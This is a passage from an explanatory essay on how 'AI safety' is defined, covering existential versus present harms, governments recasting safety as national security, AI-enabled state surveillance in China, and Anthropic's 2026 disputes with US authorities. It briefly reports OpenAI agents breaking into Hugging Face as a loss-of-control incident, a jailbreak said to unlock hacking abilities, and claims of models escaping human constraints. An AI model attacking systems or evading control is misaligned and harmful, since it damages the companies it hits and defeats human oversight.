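It also applies to one of Loi and colleagues' own arguments. They describe a path to collapse in which human rights violations weaken democracy, countries lose the ability to cooperate, and humanity can't deal with threats to its existence. They call this about as plausible as collapse through misaligned AI. Nobody can check that with repeated trials, such as coin tosses, either. They accept that the broader claim, that longtermists neglect complicated dangers like this one, needs empirical research.

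Loi and colleagues also think that worrying about extinction is convenient for AI companies, because it doesn't threaten their profits unless AI escapes control, and then profits would no longer matter. They add that a company can look responsible by funding research on distant dangers without answering for what its products do today. This is a fair suspicion about companies that talk about extinction while they keep building, but it fits critics like Soares much less well, because doing what these critics want would cost the companies a great deal.

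Others reach a similar ranking of risks by predicting how AI will develop. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected it to transform the economy over decades, because a new ability has little effect until people build products with it and organizations change how they work. A model that reads medical scans well doesn't help patients until someone turns it into a product, a hospital buys it, and the radiologists adjust their routines.

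Narayanan and Kapoor thought people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If they are right, the most important risks are familiar ones, such as discrimination, lost jobs, inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. Policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence could then make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from shocks, whatever the cause.

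The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes much of this, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling AI is enough without aligning it. The group, which forecasts the development of AI, also objects to labeling some risks "speculative" and then giving them less priority. This last disagreement matters even if Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is sensible, because they aimed to describe the median outcome and didn't put a probability on the others. Unlikely outcomes can still justify precautions, which is why people buy fire insurance for houses that will probably never burn down.

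Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their emphasis. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think people and organizations will set the pace of change. They see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers by leading AI agents.

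In their new essay, Kapoor and colleagues say they think many AI executives, and some of the industry's harshest critics, wrongly assume that superintelligence would remove every obstacle. They also criticize people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example. If AI finds new drugs faster, clinical trials will be the slow part, so they ask whether we can speed up the trials without making them less reliable. They treat alignment as one defense among many, and resilience as the most neglected one.

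The view that AI safety covers every harm from AI is no longer quite the view that present harms should come first. Events in 2026 also made that second view harder to state, because putting present harms first no longer means leaving loss of control for later. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a small loss of control harmed an actual company.

### How small harms could add up

Another way to bring the two sides together is to argue that present harms could lead to an existential catastrophe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote *AI Safety for Everyone*, distinguished decisive risks from accumulative ones in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk is a sudden disaster, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms that make each other worse, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and the erosion of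 political institutions. Society might survive each harm alone, but together they could leave it so fragile that a shock it would once have withstood causes a permanent collapse.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that present AI raises the danger from other threats. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a civilization-ending war is one in a thousand each year, or about 10 percent over a century. If AI-generated lies and faulty warning systems doubled the yearly chance, the chance over a century would rise to about 18 percent. The AI would not have destroyed anything by itself, and the change would be hard to notice from one year to the next.

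Researchers have documented many of the separate harms, but nobody has observed them combining into an irreversible collapse, so the claim that they could rests on argument alone. The claim also depends on how quickly societies repair damage. Courts overturn bad decisions, engineers fix insecure software, and voters sometimes remove governments that lied to them. Damage accumulates only if it arrives faster than people can repair it, or if it destroys their means of repair. A government that uses AI to rig elections is more worrying in this respect than a biased hiring program, because fair elections are one of the ways people correct other harms.

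If the accumulative argument is right, people who define AI safety as preventing existential catastrophe should include a good deal of work on misinformation, surveillance and discrimination. But it would be strange to include this work only because these harms could add up to a catastrophe, since somebody who loses a job to a biased program is harmed whether or not that contributes to the end of civilization. The argument could also make the definition too broad, because bad schools and government debt make societies fragile too.

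### Concept creep

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that the meaning of "safety" has already stretched in two directions. It takes the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to cover more over time. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against somebody with less power. It later came to include milder behavior, such as unintended or one-time acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also came to include different kinds of behavior, such as shunning a colleague or intimidating somebody online, which he calls horizontal creep.

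Fearnley and Habli compare AI safety with the older field of safety engineering. Safety engineers usually call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health traditionally meant things like death, burns and severe trauma. In discussions of AI safety, harm has come to include less severe effects, such as anxiety and reduced emotional wellbeing, as well as discrimination, the erosion of democracy and human extinction.

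By the standards of engineers who worked on brakes and nuclear reactors, a superintelligent machine taking over the world is as new a safety concern as biased loans. This is awkward for people who want to reserve "AI safety" for extinction and think biased loans don't belong under the term.

Fearnley and Habli see drawbacks in this expansion. After the 2023 summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti had the same worry about giving one agency too many jobs. A vague term also makes it easier for a company to present a general improvement in its model as a safety improvement.

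Fearnley and Habli also see benefits in a broader definition. In several dangerous industries, a company has to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If "safety" can mean many things, the company has to say which harms it considered, why they matter and who would bear the remaining risk. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They warn that safety could become meaningless if everything is a safety issue, but also that the traditional definition might miss real harms.

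The best reply to the charge of concept creep is that the meaning of "safety" widened only after the technology changed. The older list of harms covered physical injuries such as burns and crushing, which suited the machines of the time. An engineer who used only that list could certify a hiring program as safe because it causes no physical injury, without considering the people it turns down for jobs. A broad term can still be precise if people specify which harms a system is supposed to be safe from.

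This reply doesn't solve the practical problem. Engineers can estimate how often a brake will fail by testing many brakes, but there is no comparable test for how much a chatbot weakens democracy. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) therefore propose a compromise that adds psychological harms to the traditional list but leaves out systemic ones, which they think current safety methods can't handle. That seems reasonable for an engineer who has to sign a safety case, but it doesn't justify excluding systemic harms from AI safety as a whole, because current methods can't handle extinction very well either.

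### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Much of the hostility between the two sides comes from the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the obvious answer that we could care about both, though whether people do is an empirical question.

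In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They ran three online survey experiments and published their analysis plans in advance. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked how worried people were about different dangers.

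When Hoes and Gilardi assigned headlines at random, those about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were also much more worried about present harms to begin with. The random assignment makes these results good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't reduce other concerns, at least in the short run. Years of alarming coverage might have different effects.

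Opponents of extinction talk can reply that survey participants' views were never their main concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. People can start worrying about extinction without worrying less about discrimination, but foundations have limited money to divide between the two, and legislators have limited time for hearings.

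There is some evidence about institutions, though it's harder to interpret. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. They also describe a fellowship it funded that placed a technology adviser in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about extinction had money and access, but not that anyone else lost either as a result. Open Philanthropy grew out of a project at the charity evaluator GiveWell, so without AI safety some of its money might have gone to global health rather than to research on biased algorithms.

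Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* finds the same pattern in regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI discussed civil rights and labor, but its strongest obligations were for companies that trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A more recent example is the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which dropped bias and privacy. Its editors had to choose between topics, unlike participants in a survey experiment. But we don't know whether legislators would have written stronger protections for workers if nobody had mentioned extinction.

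*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) identifies this as a general weakness of the distraction claim. Critics often say, for example, that talk of extinction creates hype, and that hype draws investment into AI and attention away from its harms. Both claims need evidence, and the investment has a simpler explanation, which would make the talk of extinction a result of the investment rather than its cause. ChatGPT impressed people, who put money into similar systems, and the rapid progress that followed made others worry about extinction.

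A better test would compare funders or legislatures that began working on extinction risk at different times, and check whether their work on present harms then shrank relative to that of the others. Until someone does this, the claim looks doubtful for the public and unproven for institutions.

### The split between research communities

Researchers could also neglect each other's problems without anyone being distracted, because they don't work together. Roytburg and Miller found that about 83 percent of collaborations stay within either the safety camp or the ethics camp. They collected 102,329 papers from conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. They then linked any two people who had written a paper together and measured how hard it is to get from one camp to the other through these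 links.

Paths of five steps or fewer from a safety researcher reached only 16.9 percent of ethics researchers. When the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random among the same people, the figure was 21.5 percent. The camps are therefore further apart than chance would produce, though not enormously.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the camps. The best-connected 1 percent of authors account for 58 percent of the shortest routes between the camps, compared with 52.9 percent when the labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore seems to arise because some people have a great many co-authors, which would happen in any field.

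The split looks less severe when measured by author: of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51 percent had used terms from both lists. Vocabulary is also an imperfect guide to what people study. Someone studying why a model rejected a loan application may call the subject "transparency", while someone studying why a model lied may call it "interpretability", though both are trying to understand the inner workings of the same kind of system. Sorting papers by their terms could put them in different camps.

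The network doesn't show why the camps formed. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the distraction claim keeps ethics researchers away from safety, while safety researchers find calls for "justice" hard to turn into instructions for an engineer. They didn't test this explanation against more ordinary ones, such as separate university departments and funding sources. They recommend joint conference sessions and shared tests, including one in which a model would have to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and also treat different groups of people fairly. Such a test would show whether improving a model at one makes it worse at the other, which neither camp can find out by measuring only the one it studies.

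## How governments came to treat AI safety as national security

Researchers disagree about what AI safety means, but a government that sets up a safety institute has to decide what to test. Britain initially chose a broad scope. When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government created the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore "all the risks", which, according to The Independent, ranged from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers.

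The summit Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park that November focused mostly on the extreme dangers, and Vice President Kamala Harris objected. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, recalls her example of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. "Is that not existential for her?" Harris asked. Wang calls AI safety a boundary object, a term that lets groups with different aims cooperate without agreeing on a definition. Such a term is much more useful at a summit, where diplomats want a declaration everyone can sign, than in a laboratory.

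By February 2025, the summit no longer had "safety" in its title. It met in Paris as the AI Action Summit, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute a few days later, and Fortune (2025) noted that the minister's talk of unleashing growth closely matched the American argument against being risk-averse. The 2026 summit, in New Delhi, was called the AI Impact Summit.

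### The renamed institutes

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at a defense conference in Munich. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study how AI can help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

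Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change". Both statements could be true if the institute had never done much about bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, did say it had focused on security from the start, but that isn't what Sunak had promised. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

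The American institute changed its name that June to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would examine adversaries' AI systems for hidden backdoors. It would also defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, a trade policy task that has little to do with safety in any sense.

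A strict reading of "demonstrable" excludes any risk supported only by forecasts or argument. In June 2025, that would have excluded most of the reasons to worry about loss of control. The exclusion mattered less a year later, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in an incident that was both a loss of control and a cyberattack.

### Why security agencies might be the right people

The best argument for the narrower job is that governments can do things that nobody else can. If a model explains how to make a pathogen spread more easily, a university tester may be unable to judge whether the explanation would help a terrorist, because the answer may depend on facts that governments keep secret for good reason. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, relies on this advantage. Under the order,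 the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners.

Governments can also use the law to prosecute hackers, stop exports, and outlaw AI tools built to make images of child abuse, as Britain planned to do. They have a mandate, since almost everyone, whatever their politics, wants the state to prevent a chemical attack. A narrow remit is meant to keep that work out of political fights over what chatbots say. Albergotti worried that giving one agency too many jobs would draw it into those fights.

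The American experience suggests that a narrow remit doesn't keep speech out of testing. CAISI, a government body, still judged what chatbots said about politics, though only foreign ones, and published findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Representative Ro Khanna complained in August that CAISI had stopped doing so.

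The public has also learned less as the security agencies have taken over. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director four days after he started. In May the government agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. That same month, the Commerce Department removed details of the agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but didn't release it, according to CBS News' *White House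 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that an order of September 29 made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it money and attention. Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force and, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence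 director Jay Clayton* (2026), put the director of national intelligence in charge of it.

Britain's institute also turned toward security, and it is still the British government's main office for overseeing the most advanced models. The word "security" therefore can't fully explain the trouble in Washington.

### How official texts sort the risks

Officials who write about AI risk have sorted it in different ways. The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers only general-purpose AI and sorts risks by whether they arise from malicious use, from malfunctions, or from effects on society as a whole, such as lost jobs. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, selected risks by the size of the harm. It dealt with the largest models and with disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill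 of Rights, which was published in 2022 and never had the force of law, started from the people a system affects and what they are entitled to.

The healthcare program described earlier, which underrated how sick Black patients were, is treated differently under each document. SB 1047 wouldn't have covered it, because the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a program that predicts medical costs can't help anybody build a weapon. Under the Blueprint, the program is plainly unsafe, because it discriminates in ordinary use and an independent audit should have caught that. The International AI Safety Report doesn't cover programs that do only one job, as this one does. If a hospital had gotten the same result from a general-purpose model, the 2025 edition's discussion of bias would have applied, but the 2026 edition left bias out.

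Conversely, a chatbot could treat every patient fairly, pass its audits, and still show a hacker how to cut off the hospital's power. Wang attributes the difference to the conditions each text assumes. The Blueprint follows conventional safety science, which tries to keep risk acceptably low when people use a product normally. SB 1047 was partly about people who deliberately use products in ways their makers never intended.

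### The directive of June 12, 2026

On June 12, Anthropic received a directive barring foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that the method opened up unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that in the demonstration the company reviewed, the model found only a few minor flaws that were already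 known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence and hadn't published the directive, so it was hard for outsiders to judge who was right.

The Commerce Department relied on export law. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thought it was new for the department to treat an AI model as a controlled technology and to treat using the model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software wasn't an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to change that. The department's export chief later told a House committee that the directive had gone through no interagency review and hadn't needed one, according to S&P Global (2026).

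On June 26 the department let selected American organizations that protect critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It ended the directive on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). By then Anthropic had accepted conditions that, according to DW, included looking for security risks and dealing with them.

If the danger was as serious as the government feared, acting within days under an existing law was an advantage. But export law distinguishes people by nationality, and a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. The government also left the rules unclear for everyone else. Trump's order of June 2 had said that its section on new models did not authorize compulsory licensing, but ten days later a company needed a license under a different law.

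Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) warned that without broader safety rules the department might have only private, one-off letters to use, which don't make the threat clear to the public. Some people suspected that the letter had more to do with Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon.

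### China's official language

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so Chinese officials have never had to choose between the two terms. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) on governing AI worldwide.

Qing Yuan lists nearly every concern together, including deepfakes of politicians' voices, biased algorithms, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. The list ends with advanced models that already show signs of escaping human constraints and that might, in an "intelligence explosion", develop goals of their own and threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also says that AI attacks hit several cities' utilities in 2026 but doesn't name the cities, so the essay is weak evidence about the attacks, though better evidence of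 what the party's journal will now print.

jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. It may be only the journal's view, though, and the essay doesn't call for slowing down. Two months earlier, The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argued that Beijing was more immediately afraid of people using AI to tear society apart. Four days after the essay came out, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, without giving much detail.

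Qing Yuan also objects to countries that stretch the idea of national security to cover AI, and criticizes unilateral export controls. That is a fair description of the June directive, but the criticism is less persuasive because China had proposed export controls on its own AI technologies a month before the essay appeared.

### Misuse by the state itself

All of these governments describe the danger as coming from someone or something else. Kyle promised protection from people who would use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". Lutnick's statement and Trump's order are about adversaries, criminals and insecure systems. Qing Yuan attributes the danger to criminals, rival powers and the machines themselves. None of them discusses a government using AI against its own citizens. The omission may not be deliberate, since security agencies exist to look for enemies,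 but it leaves a large gap in any definition of AI safety based on these accounts.

Constitutions and human rights treaties already limit what governments may do, and courts enforce both, so it would be odd to ask a laboratory inside a government department to police the government. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used face recognition unlawfully, after a Cardiff man named Ed Bridges sued. The June directive also led to a lawsuit. According to Mayer Brown, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

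I doubt that many people whom a government secretly watches are in a position to sue it.

In 2013 the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it couldn't show that the government had watched them or was about to. Judges also tend to defer to governments on national security, so courts are likely to examine AI policy less closely as governments treat more of it as a security matter. Where the ruling party controls the courts, as in China, they can hardly check the government.

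Courts also need technical evidence. South Wales Police lost its case partly because it had never properly checked its software for racial or sex bias. Such checks require expertise, and bias is one of the two subjects that Britain's institute set aside when it changed its name.

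## Whether AI strengthens state repression

A government's use of AI to watch people doesn't show that AI has made repression worse, since it may only have replaced methods that worked about as well. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, watched people without AI. In 1989 it had about 90,000 full-time employees and roughly twice as many informants in a country of 16 million. It helps to look first at which parts of repression AI makes cheaper, and then at whether people protest less where the police have it.

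### From a camera to an arrest

Repression with AI usually takes four steps. First, the police collect data from street cameras, phones, checkpoints and payment records. They then identify the people in it. A face-recognition program, for example, turns each face into a list of numbers, compares it with lists made from identity-card photographs, and reports the closest match. Next, a program combines each person's records and scores how suspicious that person is. Finally, somebody acts on the score by questioning the person, refusing them a passport or locking them up.

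AI helps repressive states most with identification and scoring. In 1980 the police could film a demonstration, but they would have needed weeks to identify 5,000 people from the footage, so most of the crowd could count on the police not to try.

Language models make it cheaper for a state to read what people say. A keyword search can find every message that contains the word "protest", but people get around it with jokes and code words. A language model can often follow what a conversation is about, including speech that software has transcribed. If each person produces 16,000 words a day in talk and messages, an officer who reads 240 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 115,000 words, enough to cover seven people. Covering ten million people would take about 1.4 million officers. At an assumed price of ten cents per million words, a model could do the same reading for about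 $6 million a year. Even at a hundred times that cost, the model would be much cheaper than the officers, though collecting all that speech would be harder than reading it. This is an estimate of what a government could do, and no government is known to do it on that scale.

AI also makes mistakes, and when the police are looking for something rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct matches. Suppose 1,000 of those ten million people are organizing protests, and a system catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 990 organizers and about 100,000 people who have organized nothing. This list would be nearly useless to police who had to justify each arrest in court, but a government willing to detain everyone on it would catch almost all the organizers.

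China's government came close to this in Xinjiang, the western region home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, describe a system there that combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI-driven risk scores. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to the system and found that it directed officers to investigate people for reasons such as using too much electricity. Leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year show that in one week of June 2017 the system produced 24,412 names of "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps, which they called education and training centers, and put another 706 in criminal detention.

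This is strong evidence that a government locked up thousands of people after a computer listed them. It's less clear how much AI contributed. A rule that flags high electricity use hardly needs machine learning, and officials still had to search phones, question people and run the camps. A determined government can also do terrible things without computers, as Stalin's did when it deported whole peoples using paper lists.

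### What happened where the police bought face recognition

We can't measure how much AI added to repression in Xinjiang by studying Xinjiang alone, because we can't observe Xinjiang without AI. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) made a comparison across China instead. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news reports. From nearly three million government contracts, they identified 28,023 between public security agencies, such as the police, and companies that make face recognition. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang Province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people. The researchers then tracked China's prefectures, the level of government below the provinces, quarter by quarter.

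They found that the police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), purchases in the next quarter were higher by about 0.2 standard deviations. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Unrest might not have caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city could have both more protests and a larger police budget. To check, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm can affect whether people protest there too, but it shouldn't otherwise affect how much face recognition the police buy three months later. If purchases still follow the part of unrest that depends on the weather, then unrest probably caused them. Beraja and colleagues let a statistical procedure select useful combinations of 18 weather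 measurements, so that they couldn't pick the ones that gave the answer they wanted. The effect they estimated this way was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because the police buy face recognition where they expect unrest. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if face recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues instead studied weather that usually brings unrest, and found that it brings less to prefectures that already have a lot of the technology. An extra standard deviation of face recognition reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. Where the police had bought both face recognition and cameras, the reduction was more than half, though cameras alone made no clear difference.

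When other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, bought face recognition, it had no clear effect on unrest. This suggests that fewer protests resulted from the police having the technology, rather than from well-run cities buying more technology of every kind and also having less unrest.

The estimate isn't very precise. Beraja and colleagues ran four versions of the main calculation, with different controls for things like local income and population. All four gave similar answers, but two were statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a threshold that chance alone would meet one time in ten. Even if the weather was random, the purchases weren't, and a prefecture that bought a lot of face recognition may also have done other things to prevent protests. Beraja and colleagues checked several other explanations, including police hiring and local officials' hopes of promotion,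 and none explained the result, but they couldn't rule out every possibility.

The count of unrest also depends on news reports, which may be censored. Beraja and colleagues got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, so censorship is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But if the police used face recognition to break up a gathering before any reporter heard of it, the gathering would be missing from the data.

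Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data end before language models were widely available, so the effect on protest of governments using these models to read large amounts of text remains unmeasured.

The title *AI-tocracy* refers to a cycle in which repression also improves AI. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest were producing about 49 percent more software two years later, including software for commercial customers. They were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract was with a non-police agency in a place with similar unrest. Economists have often expected autocracies to fall behind in technology because rulers fear change and inventors fear that the state will take what they build. If selling to the police pays for better AI, an autocracy could fall less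 far behind.

### Why protests in China have kept rising

Carrozza and colleagues, writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), point out that the China Dissent Monitor, a project that records protests, has counted more of them even as surveillance has grown. We might expect fewer if face recognition prevented protests. People in China still protest over unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water. In 2022, anger at covid lockdowns grew into the "white paper" protests, in which some people criticized the country's leaders directly despite heavy censorship.

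Carrozza and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the risks of protesting from the reasons for it. Surveillance makes organizing riskier, but it doesn't remove grievances such as unpaid wages. They also suggest that surveillance can create discontent, because people who know the state is watching them and censoring their messages may trust it less, and research has linked lower trust to more protest.

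Both groups of researchers could be right. Suppose an economic slump would double the number of protests from 100 to 200 without surveillance, but face recognition prevents a quarter of them. The number still rises to 150. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing dissent. Their findings are good evidence against the view that AI gives rulers total control, but Beraja and colleagues claimed much less than that.

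Carrozza and colleagues think AI poses a greater danger in countries that don't yet have a system like China's. The Communist Party spent decades building a network of neighborhood committees, local officials and police stations, and later added digital tools. A government without such a network can now buy a ready-made surveillance system, often under a label such as "safe city". Carrozza and colleagues name Myanmar's military junta as an obvious customer, but say governments in Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia are interested too. Once a government connects face recognition to a national identity database, later governments may find the system hard to remove, and one of them may be more willing to abuse it.

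This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from China. Carrozza and colleagues don't measure what happened to protests or elections after countries bought these systems. Their account of China also gives some reason to doubt that the systems will work as well elsewhere. If China's control depends on local officials who know their neighbors and can visit them at home, a country that buys only the cameras may gain much less control from them.

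Researchers could find out by following cities and countries that bought similar systems at different times. Governments that are planning a crackdown are more likely to buy surveillance, so the best comparisons would be with places that tried to buy it and failed for an unrelated reason, such as a supplier's bankruptcy. Researchers would need protest counts that the police can't influence and a record of what protesters demanded, because a ruler might want a country with many small protests about wages and none about its leaders. If a purchase reduced political protest even where the state had few local officials, that would support Carrozza and colleagues' fear about ready-made systems. If it did so only alongside a network of local officials like China's, the danger abroad would be smaller than they think.

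Repeating the weather analysis with data from after 2020 would also be useful. Protesters may have learned to avoid face recognition, in which case the effect should have shrunk, or language models may have made it larger.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 a contract dispute raised the question of who should limit a democratic government's use of AI. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a person deciding on each attack.

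The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed. In January Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

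Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

Anthropic argued, partly on technical grounds, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. It also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. For example, American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An officer might use such data to follow a few people, but an AI system could combine it with other records to follow nearly everyone, and each purchase might still be lawful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he accepted that the government makes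 military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's case begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change surveillance law, but nobody elected Anthropic, so a company that forbids a lawful use overrules the people the public chose to make that decision. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) said a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he thought it couldn't become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". His institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the related appeal.

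The Pentagon also had practical worries. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to the company's limits. In combat, waiting for an answer could get soldiers killed. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had assured the department that the company had no objection.

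Nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, so the military also has to rely partly on trust that its supplier hasn't hidden anything in the next version. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On this view, the department could reasonably prefer a supplier that didn't object to what the military might do with its product.

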